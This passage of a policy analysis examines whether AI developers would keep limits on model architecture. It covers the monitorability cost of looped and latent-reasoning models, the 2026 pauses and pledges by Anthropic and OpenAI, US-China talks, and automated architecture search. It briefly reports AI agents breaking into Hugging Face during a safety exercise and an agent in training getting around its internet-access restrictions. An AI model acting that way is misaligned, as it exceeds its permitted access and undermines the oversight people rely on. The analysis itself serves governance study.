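A loop increases the computation needed for each token. With Astral Codex Ten's invented figures, going from 120 layers to the equivalent of 180 adds about half, so a prompt takes less computation only if the model writes at least a third fewer tokens. If it writes as many as before, the loop may still save memory by replacing real layers, but it saves no computation compared with a model that has 180 real layers. To the extent that a developer wants loops in order to reduce the computation per prompt, it benefits from the same reduction in written reasoning that makes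 the model harder to monitor.

Earlier research by OpenAI points to the same trade-off. According to Inc. Russia, the company found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power. That extra computing power is the monitorability tax, and a company that handles millions of prompts and alone chose the more readable model would have to absorb the cost or charge its customers more.

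The norm brought OpenAI some criticism but apparently did it little other harm. The company released Astra two days after The Information's report. But Pachocki answered the critics quickly and offered a number that they could hold the company to later. He did not argue that monitorability was unimportant or that OpenAI was free to build whatever it liked. This suggests that OpenAI cares about being seen to keep the norm. It is weaker evidence that the norm changed the design, because a company that had chosen its model's depth for purely commercial reasons could have made the same statement.

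Pachocki's worry that confused reporting could start a race fits the assurance game. In the earlier two-firm example with a 7 per cent chance of disaster, a firm complied only if it was at least 60 per cent confident that its rival would too. A news report that lowered its confidence from 70 to 50 per cent would lead it to defect, even if the report was wrong. OpenAI could have reduced that danger by publishing how many times Astra's layers repeat and how deep GPT-4 was, but those figures would also have helped competitors. The same conflict between inspection and secrecy has obstructed arms control.

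A similar conflict may explain why OpenAI asked the UK AI Security Institute to process Astra's full written reasoning only with OpenAI's own models for a time. The institute complained that this made its tests less effective and harder to compare. Exame does not give OpenAI's motive, but rivals can use a model's reasoning text to train their own models. The text that lets inspectors check a model is therefore also worth stealing, and a developer that makes its models' reasoning more readable has more to protect.

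The norm also gives developers little incentive to report declines in monitorability. OpenAI tested for monitorability, published the decline it found and attracted most of the criticism. A rival that ran no tests or kept the results to itself would have avoided criticism unless one of its employees talked to a journalist. Because openness is voluntary, the norm in practice mainly disadvantages the developers that comply.

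None of this shows that OpenAI would break a limit it had signed. It had promised no particular depth, and it may have sincerely judged that Astra's depth was safe. The temptation to add more loops may not have been large either. If extra loops add as little as the rough guess quoted earlier suggests, OpenAI gave up little by using only a few, and it may not have wanted more. The temptation would be greater if automated research found a way to train models that benefit from hundreds of loops. OpenAI would then have to choose between the norm and a much better model, knowing that Anthropic and Google had reportedly considered the same technique.

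## How AI developers and governments have acted on promises to slow down

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to slow their work for safety, and both at times held back training. None of this concerned architecture, but it shows what developers will give up when their rivals may not do the same. A pause is easier for a developer to accept than an architecture limit would be, because work can resume after some weeks, while a renounced design is unavailable for as long as the limit lasts. Keeping a promise to pause is therefore no guarantee that a developer would keep an architecture limit, and a developer that broke such a promise would be unlikely to keep one.

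### Pledges and pauses up to September 2026

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it removed that pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. But a pledge to pause matters most when a competitor is close, because a company that is far ahead risks little by pausing.

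Anthropic broke no agreement by doing this, since it had made the pledge unilaterally and was free to change it. It made the change openly, much as Japan gave notice before leaving the Washington treaty. If each developer wrote an architecture limit into its own policy, it could revise that limit just as easily once a forbidden design looked valuable.

By June, Anthropic held that developers should slow down together, in a way that each could verify. In its report *When AI Builds Itself*, the company warned that AI systems might be designing and training their own successors within two years. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic called on the major laboratories to slow down or pause only days after it had reportedly filed for a stock market flotation. The June statement deserves little weight, mainly because it required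 nothing of Anthropic unless others agreed, though the timing also invites suspicion.

OpenAI stopped some work that summer, though it had pressing reasons of its own. In July, nearly 700 agents built with its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent in training got around its restrictions on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India.

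OpenAI's November essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, describes the September pause as having "a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. OpenAI alone decided how long each pause should last, and by mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. A company whose agents have attacked outsiders has legal and commercial reasons to stop, even if it has no competitors. The pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can halt training at short notice, but weaker evidence that it would do so to keep an agreement.

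#### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei proposed a plan for the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which he published in September. By pacing he meant that developers would go on training models but take enough time to make them safe. He thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps:

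1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which would not limit the pace of AI development. The second and third steps would, but Amodei made them depend on other companies and on governments.

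That order makes sense in an assurance game, because a developer that lets evaluators in gives its rivals a reason to trust it before it has given up any competitive advantage. Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verifying any later commitment and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Sam Altman responded within days. According to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, he said that OpenAI would accept a slower pace than it could manage but would not stop. He also said that the company now writes a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the work is safe enough to begin, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. OpenAI writes these safety cases itself and decides how much to show outsiders.

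Amodei thought that some useful kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, while Altman said that companies could start without new legislation or an antitrust exemption. Both could be right, since a company can pause on its own. But a prosecutor might see an agreement among AI developers to hold back a better design as much like the one between the American car makers.

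As thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading developers signed a letter on pacing frontier AI development because they wanted their companies to have the option of slowing down. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter, but the endorsement did not commit either company to a particular delay.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, its main elements are internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is not legally binding, so a company that ignored it would risk its reputation and perhaps the president's goodwill.

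An auditor could at least tell the public whether a company followed its own rules, but the accord leaves each company free to choose how fast it works and which designs it uses. It is therefore more useful as a precedent for outside scrutiny than as evidence that the signatories would accept a limit on either.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed on 30 November

Two months later, both companies went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Full recursive self-improvement means AI building better AI with no human taking part. Amodei thinks today's models cannot do this but might be able to soon.

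He also described what Anthropic had begun to do voluntarily. The table compares this with what he wants from the law. Its details come from The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

| | What Anthropic has done | What Amodei wants the law to require |
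|---|---|---|
| Wait before a new frontier model helps to improve its successors | 14 days, perhaps more later | 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend |
| Holding back a model | Moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, or later if it is not satisfied with its safety work by then | No training or deployment above certain levels of capability until safety and security improve to match |
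| Outside scrutiny | An agreement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models | Evaluators inside each company, and tests by government agencies or organisations that they license |

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, as Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

#### What the 14-day wait costs

The wait applies to research meant to make later models more capable, and begins once Anthropic has trained a model that "advances the frontier". According to Freedom Bunker, safety research is exempt.

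Anthropic can continue capability research with the previous model during the wait, so it loses only the extra speed that the new model would have provided. If the new model made research 20 per cent faster, the company would lose 2.8 days of work at the old pace during a 14-day wait and 18 days during a 90-day wait. If the new model doubled the pace, the losses would be 14 and 90 days. The promise therefore becomes harder to keep the more a new model improves on the last, as would an architecture limit.

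The wait is also the pledge most relevant to architecture, because it delays when a new model can start looking for better designs. But Anthropic itself decides which models advance the frontier and which projects count as safety research, while a law would need someone outside the company to make those decisions. A project to make looped models easier to monitor could qualify as safety research even if it also taught the company how to train better ones.

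#### What the six-week delay costs

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model, mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

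Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months means three, the delay is nearly half the gap. METR, which had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated in November that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of work now brings as much progress as twelve weeks did then.

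The true cost is probably lower than that, because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed full internal use of one of them. Amodei called these delays costly, although Anthropic had updated its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, in recent months, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

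Investors did not seem to punish the company. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and WPXI reports that they rose by almost 16 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. One day's price change is not enough to establish what investors thought of the delay itself. They may also have judged that six weeks would do the company little harm, in which case the rise is no guide to how they would react if it permanently lost a better design.

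#### OpenAI's evolving limits

In its essay of 30 November, OpenAI proposes two principles for the whole industry. The first is a limit on how much smarter than people AI may become, which developers could relax as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. The second is a series of capability thresholds, which a developer could pass only by showing that it had sufficient safeguards for each one. OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, and would make monitorability the main test for passing the first threshold.

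OpenAI says it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that shared standards would keep careful developers from falling behind. In the terms of the earlier models, it wants to reduce the disadvantage of complying alone. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman described the limit on intelligence as "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. OpenAI did not propose any numbers or penalties in the essay, or a delay or waiting period to match Anthropic's.

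The company also wants the standards to accommodate different technical approaches, which would rule out a ban on a particular design. OpenAI reportedly uses recurrent depth in Astra, so it has an interest in a rule about monitorability rather than design. Under such a rule, a developer could add any number of loops as long as its model still passed the test.

There is a good case for this because other things besides loops also reduce monitorability. But developers would get the result only after paying to train the model, when they would be most tempted to dispute it. OpenAI itself expects that interpreting its standards will require some judgement.

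### What competitors did in the meantime

Anthropic's competitors, including OpenAI, released models throughout the autumn. Google released four Gemini 4 models between the middle of October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, which reposts news and commentary and is not a strong source. Google said the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

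These companies broke no promise by releasing models, because they had not promised to stop. They also released the models before Anthropic announced its delay, so the releases could not have been a response to it. It will become clearer in 2027 whether competitors use the six weeks to pull ahead or delay some of their own training.

Amodei expects some other AI developers to follow Anthropic's example because careful companies find it easier to recruit. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice influenced their choice. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward. If this works, a developer that kept an architecture limit would have an advantage in recruiting, even while its rivals did not keep the limit.

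thezvi likes this mechanism but suspects that candidates sometimes praise a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic. He also objects that a company has to stay near the front to have this influence, and so encourages everyone else to go faster. There is some evidence for Amodei's view, since OpenAI soon promised to admit embedded evaluators too. But that was the cheapest of his three steps, and it is much less clear that competitors would copy a practice that slowed them down.

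### Whether outsiders could check

The most common doubt about Anthropic's delay is whether the company really delayed anything. One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the later stages of training. Every developer has such gaps between large runs. From outside, a gap that a company had already planned looks the same as one it created for safety.

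Another commenter replied that faking such a public promise would be outrageous enough for an employee to expose it. A third thought Amodei would not give up people's trust for a small gain, unless superintelligence was only months away. The players in the earlier games cooperated less when they could see the end coming. If developers do the same, a record of honest pauses in 2026 would be a poor guide to how they would treat a forbidden design they expected to decide the race.

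METR's work at Anthropic suggests that outsiders can learn a lot if a company gives them access, since METR's estimate of the pace of progress was unflattering to a company calling for a slowdown. Someone with the same access could presumably find out when Anthropic had planned to start pretraining and whether it had held back. Checking an architecture would require even closer access.

Developers seem least willing to give that kind of access. thezvi thinks that embedded evaluators have received less access than Anthropic and OpenAI promised because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide. He also doubts that the risk assessments in Amodei's proposed law would be hard to game. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework that it wrote to comply with California's law on frontier AI and another that it uses for its real decisions. A developer could just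 as easily declare, for the regulator's benefit, that a model's design complied with a limit, unless an inspector could compare the declaration with the model.

### Who gains from a slowdown

Some critics think the proposed rules would mainly protect the companies that are already ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil quoted by Freedom Bunker, argues that regulation designed for companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and shut out everybody else. He adds that Amodei, who says a lot about aligning AI, doesn't discuss how to align the officials who could switch it off. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, has also complained that such rules favour incumbents.

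Amodei acknowledged in September that his support for regulation has led to accusations of regulatory capture. The main burdens in his plan, such as embedded evaluators and waiting periods, would fall on frontier developers, so a small firm like Argil would avoid most of them. The accusation is stronger in the case of a start-up that is catching up, because it would face these burdens just as it became a serious competitor.

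This danger could be greater with architecture. A company that had invested heavily in ordinary transformers would profit from a ban on loops, while one that had mastered loops would profit from a rule that permitted a few of them. Negotiators should therefore expect each developer to describe its own design as the safe one. A developer would also feel less obliged to follow a definition it thought was written to suit a rival.

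#### Handing the lead to others

Amodei rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. thezvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out he was wrong, and wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant party.

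RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defends the refusal to stop alone with a hypothetical example. Suppose a company thinks a good outcome has an 80 per cent chance if it builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely.

The calculation changes if other companies might follow. If a shared pause raised the chance of a good outcome to 95 per cent (an invented figure), the company should pause when it thinks the others are more than 57 per cent likely to do so too. This is another assurance game, and it requires fairly high confidence in the others. The argument for carrying on also depends on the company believing that it is more careful than its rivals. If several companies believe this about themselves, each will conclude that it should not stop first. They could use the same reasoning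 to justify breaking an architecture limit.

The fear of losing to China may be easier to answer. The AI Futures Project argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that a slower American frontier would leave Chinese companies with less to copy, because they learn partly from the outputs of American models and may also steal algorithms. The same would apply to a new architecture only if Chinese developers mostly got it from American developers rather than discovering it themselves.

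### The dialogue between the United States and China

The U.S. and Chinese governments have promised each other much less than the companies have promised the public. In September they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to meet by November for what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

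On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the talks had still not taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

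It is uncertain whether the November exchange took place. Trump and Xi Jinping met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for closer communication to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No separate session of the dialogue has been reported, though officials could have met without announcing it. The presidents were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

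These arrangements do not oblige either country to slow down. Even the incident channel needs more work. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Even then, the channel would be of little use for an architecture limit, because a developer might secretly adopt a forbidden design without causing an incident for years.

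Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that the relationship between the United States and China can support, because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a laggard with a real chance of catching up also kept racing, even when the leader was willing to pause.

The United States could try to change China's mind by offering something in return, and advanced chips would probably be its most valuable offer, but it is restricting access to them instead. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Amodei also wants the United States to maintain its export controls while it seeks China's cooperation on safety. Such controls may slow China without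 its consent, but the United States cannot keep them at full strength and also offer to relax them in return for a limit on architecture research.

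## How fast a better architecture is found, leaks and is copied

How much a developer or government gains by breaking an architecture limit depends on how hard it is to find a better design and how long the finder can keep it from others. Nobody has measured either directly, but automated searches, rankings of AI models and past leaks provide some evidence.

### Automated searches for new designs

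In July 2025 a group of mostly Chinese researchers published ASI-Arch, a system in which language models design other language models without human help. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied it to linear attention in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. An ordinary transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Linear attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, which needs less computation for long texts but loses some detail.

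Each round of the search had four steps:

1. A "researcher" model took one of the ten best designs so far, looked at four others from the next forty, and read notes summarizing relevant papers. It then proposed a change and wrote the code.
2. Automatic checks rejected near-copies of earlier ideas and faulty code.
3. An "engineer" model trained a small version and fixed crashes. It dropped any design that trained more than twice as slowly as the starting point, a published design called DeltaNet.
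4. An "analyst" model compared the result with related designs and recorded the lessons for later rounds.

A design's score was the average of its improvement over DeltaNet at predicting text, its improvement on benchmarks, and a grade from another language model for qualities such as novelty and elegance.

ASI-Arch tested 1,773 designs at 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of them beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues retested about 150 at 340 million parameters, counted 105 as better than the existing designs, and trained five at 1.3 billion. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU hours, or around $40,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

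The best of the five averaged 52.0 per cent on 14 accuracy tests. DeltaNet averaged 51.0 per cent, and Mamba2, a strong design by human researchers, averaged 51.4. Xu and colleagues describe the gain over DeltaNet as nearly three times Mamba2's, which is correct but makes one percentage point sound large.

The paper's original title was *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, and online critics thought it badly oversold the results. They suspected that some of the winners were lucky, since a few of 1,773 designs are bound to score well by chance. The retests at larger sizes only partly address this objection. The five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on tests that had guided the search, but by only 0.29 points on new ones, as one would expect if luck had played a part. They also trained 18 to 32 per cent more slowly than DeltaNet and needed at least 42 per cent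 more memory. DeltaNet might have caught up if it had trained for the same time instead of on the same amount of text.

Xu and colleagues used a language model to trace where the ideas in ASI-Arch's 105 successful designs came from. It classified 6.6 per cent as original and the rest as drawn from published papers or the system's own experiments. ASI-Arch is therefore better evidence that AI can refine known designs than that it can invent new ones. But refinement may be all a defector needs, since looped transformers are already known.

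#### Searches in 2026

Trying such a search now takes very little compute. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes a program released by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which a language model edits the code for training a small model, runs it for five minutes on a single GPU, and keeps the change if the result improves. That allows nearly 300 experiments a day. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends automated search to training data and learning algorithms. Its architecture figures match those of ASI-Arch and appear to come from the same run, so they don't count as a second success.

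*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, October 2026) reports a more careful test, which used 16 agents based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each agent had a briefing on a different field, such as Bayesian filtering or streaming algorithms. The agents kept private notes between experiments but could read one another's results.

In 80 rounds, the agents trained and tested 63 designs. The best one adds a small second memory to GDN2, a linear-attention design published earlier in 2026. The small memory supplies the same information whatever the model is looking up. It updates first, and the main memory then corrects the remaining error. Four agents contributed to the design in turn, and the last one switched to this update order after seeing that the reverse had made retrieval worse.

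Liu and colleagues gave every model the same amount of computation, which makes their comparison fairer than the one for ASI-Arch. At 1.3 billion parameters, the new design beat GDN2 by 1.9 points on common-sense questions and 0.9 points on finding information in real documents. But on artificial retrieval tests, its advantage shrank from 4 points at 150 million parameters to 0.4 at 1.3 billion.

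These models are tiny by commercial standards. By the common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, the largest models in this study needed about a six-thousandth of the computation that Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2. A design that does well at this size may not do so in a commercial model. But big developers can run searches at larger scales and need not publish the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company as delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. The published searches may therefore understate what a defector could achieve.

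Neither search would easily have found a design that a limit is likely to forbid. Liu and colleagues rejected any design that took more than 1.2 times as long per training step as GDN2, and a looped model that ran all its layers twice would fail that test. They also required designs to process all of a text's tokens in parallel during training, which leaves little room for a long hidden chain of reasoning from token to token. But someone who wanted a better looped model could relax these rules, and Xu and colleagues have published the code for ASI-Arch.

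### Easier rediscovery and fewer witnesses

Automation should make it easier for a second party to find the same design independently. Language models that draw on the same papers will probably try similar ideas, and about half the ideas in ASI-Arch's designs came from papers. When Xu and colleagues reran a shorter version of the search twice with a different language model, the two runs reached similar scores, although the designs may have differed.

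Suppose ten groups are searching, and each has a 2 per cent chance of finding a particular design in any month. After about three and a half months, at least one of them is more likely than not to have found it. If automation raises each group's monthly chance to 5 per cent, the time falls to about six weeks.

Under a limit on research, only defectors and outsiders would still be searching for better architectures. The compliant parties would benefit from an outsider's discovery only if the outsider published the design or used it openly.

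Automation also leaves fewer people who could report a secret project. In the earlier example based on Stigler's work, a team of ten engineers was much less likely to leak than a team of 100. A project may need even fewer people. In the search by Liu and colleagues, AI agents proposed the designs, reviewed them, wrote the code and interpreted the results. Xu and colleagues found that a collection of notes compiled by AI worked about as well as one compiled by people.

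Automated research produces extensive records. Liu and colleagues kept every proposal, review and result. An inspector or thief who could read such files would learn a great deal, but the other parties might never know that the files existed. Automation could therefore shorten a defector's lead, if outsiders are searching too, and lengthen the detection lag.

### How long leading models stay ahead

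Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

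The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The o1 models introduced a new method, training models to reason at length before they answer. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that a new kind of design might give its owner a longer lead than the median of seven weeks. That median is for individual models, and a company that replaces its own leading model stays ahead after the old model's lead ends.

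The lag is longer for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI finds that the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026; its earlier estimate was three months. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the lag is about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from pictures. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares open and closed models on an index by the company Artificial Analysis, and *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares them on WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning programs.

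| What trails what | Lag |
|---|---|
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, average in 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, behind the first closed model at its level | 3.4 months |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones at furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Open-weight models behind GPT-4 on WeirdML | more than a year |
| Chinese models behind American ones since 2023, average | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |

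The last figure, also from Epoch AI, is the most relevant to governments. If a design lets the United States keep a seven-month lead, or China close it, either government has more reason to cheat than a company that expects to lead for seven weeks.

#### Why the lag of a model is not the lag of a design

These figures are only a rough guide to how fast an architecture spreads. A company can overtake a rival by using better data or more chips, without knowing the rival's design. It may also know the design but lack the chips to use it. Some developers train their models on the outputs of a stronger one, which copies some of its abilities but not its architecture.

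Epoch AI warns that developers can raise their models' scores on the index by training for particular benchmarks, which makes the models look better than they are. If open-weight developers do this more than others, the true lag is longer than four months. Release dates can also mislead, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. A firm that broke a limit on research might never release the forbidden model, and could use it only to design its next permitted one.

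### How designs reach other developers

The easiest way to learn of a new design is to read published research. Researchers at Nvidia and MIT published Gated DeltaNet, an improved version of DeltaNet, in December 2024. About nine months later, the Chinese company Alibaba used it in Qwen3-Next, which *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* calls the first top-tier model to mix linear and ordinary attention. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, developed its own variant. GDN2 followed in 2026, and Astra's agents improved on GDN2 less than two years after Gated DeltaNet was published.

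No model except GPT-4 has led the index for as long as nine months. But Alibaba could probably have copied the design faster if it hadn't also had to decide whether the design was worth using. Publishing a model's parameters makes copying even easier, because people need to know the architecture to run the model.

Competitors can sometimes copy an advance without a paper explaining it. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that also reasoned at length, though it did not fully catch up on the WeirdML benchmark. The advance was a training method rather than an architecture, but R1 suggests that competitors can work out a great deal once they know something is possible.

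#### Employees and theft

Engineers take what they know with them when they change jobs, and California law forbids most contracts that would stop them from joining a competitor. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI employees to obtain trade secrets. OpenAI denied this.

Theft can stay hidden for a long time. In December 2015 Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving cars, downloaded about 14,000 confidential files. He then left to found a start-up, which Uber bought in 2016. Waymo, which had taken over Google's project, became suspicious a year after the download, when a supplier accidentally sent it a drawing of an Uber circuit board that resembled Waymo's. Waymo sued in February 2017, and Uber settled a year later for shares worth about $245 million.

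Another Google engineer, Linwei Ding, began copying files about the company's AI chips and data centres in May 2022, while secretly involved with Chinese technology companies. Google discovered this in December 2023, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

Neither man took the architecture of a language model, but an architecture would be easier to steal than 14,000 files. An engineer can explain the basic idea of a loop in a sentence, although the details of training the model are harder to pass on. A developer whose forbidden design was stolen would also be reluctant to sue, since it would have to describe the design to a court.

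#### What secrecy does to a limit

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture from its 2023 report on the model, citing competition and safety, and leading American developers now publish little about their designs. This secrecy lengthens the lead of a developer that breaks the limits. It also hides the violation, because one developer's silence isn't suspicious when every developer is secretive.

But secrecy also slows outsiders. If the parties to a limit published all their research so that each could see what the others were doing, outsiders could use it too, including any results that pointed towards a forbidden design. Publication makes more sense when no outsider can afford to train a large model. If an outsider has as many chips as the parties do, the parties would do better to share their designs only with one another or with a trusted monitor.

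### Published work on latent reasoning

It is too late to keep the basic ideas behind latent reasoning secret. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post written before the reports about Astra, counts at least ten papers in a year on language models with some kind of recurrence. It discusses two in detail. COCONUT converts an ordinary transformer into a latent reasoner by further training, which avoids training a recurrent model from scratch. Huginn is a looped model that researchers did train from scratch, saving computation by having it learn only from its last few passes through the loop, however many it had made. According to the post, neither had very good benchmark scores, and nobody had scaled either method up to a large model.

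Results for looped models soon improved. In October 2025 researchers at ByteDance and several universities released Ouro, a family of small looped models. They reported that the 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameter models matched ordinary models several times their size on many benchmarks. Ouro usually makes four passes through its layers, so, like other looped models, it mainly saves memory.

Full latent reasoning is appealing because a written token carries far less information than the model's internal state. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys about 17 bits, roughly as much as a single number inside the model, and the internal state at each step contains thousands of such numbers. The main obstacle is that training is slower. A transformer can learn from all the tokens of a text at once, but a model that reasons from one internal state to the next has to work through them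 in order.

That obstacle matters less in reinforcement learning, where the model must generate its answers step by step anyway. According to the post, developers until recently used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for later training, but xAI seems to have used about equal amounts for Grok 4. If this trend continues, latent reasoning could become more attractive even if nobody finds a better design.

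The post's author doubts that developers would keep their models' reasoning readable if latent models became much more capable. This is one person's judgement, but the published work does give a defector or outsider a place to start. A research ban could discourage people from improving on Ouro, but it could not remove the copies they have already downloaded.

### What open-source groups could train

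Most of the best open-weight models come from companies, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, rather than volunteers. Epoch AI estimates that training several recent ones took between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ operations each. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on the index less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the estimated computation. Having fewer chips evidently did not keep these companies far behind.

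A university group or a collection of volunteers has much less. The table shows how long training would take if each GPU did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 can achieve. The figure for Ouro is a rough calculation that assumes four passes per token.

| Model | Operations | With 8 GPUs | With 64 GPUs | With 2,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best design from Liu and colleagues, 1.3 billion parameters | 7 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 days | 7 hours | 14 minutes |
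| Smaller Ouro model | 2.6 × 10²³ | 2.6 years | 4 months | 4 days |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 42 years | 5 years | 2 months |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 650 years | 82 years | 2.6 years |

A university group with 64 GPUs could test new designs at small scale and perhaps train a model like Ouro, but could not train a leading model from scratch. Pooling chips over the internet helps somewhat. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters in data centres on three continents, using about a seventieth of the computation that went into DeepSeek-V3.2.

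A limit that covered the companies with thousands of GPUs would therefore cover nearly everyone who could train a leading model from scratch. Small groups could still do the research that shows a richer developer outside the limit what to build. They could also take a published model and convert it to the new architecture, as COCONUT did with a small transformer. Anyone can download the parameters of DeepSeek-V3.2, and if converting it took 1 per cent of the computation used to train it, a group with 64 GPUs could finish in about 19 days. Nobody is known to have successfully converted a model that large, but automated research could make it easier.

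## Proposed agreements on AI architecture

Researchers and companies have proposed many parts of an agreement on AI architecture, from public reports on model designs to a treaty that would restrict research. A proposal can help by reducing what a party gains from defecting, making defection quicker to detect, or bringing in outsiders. Most proposals so far would mainly speed up detection.

### Rules on designs and rules on results

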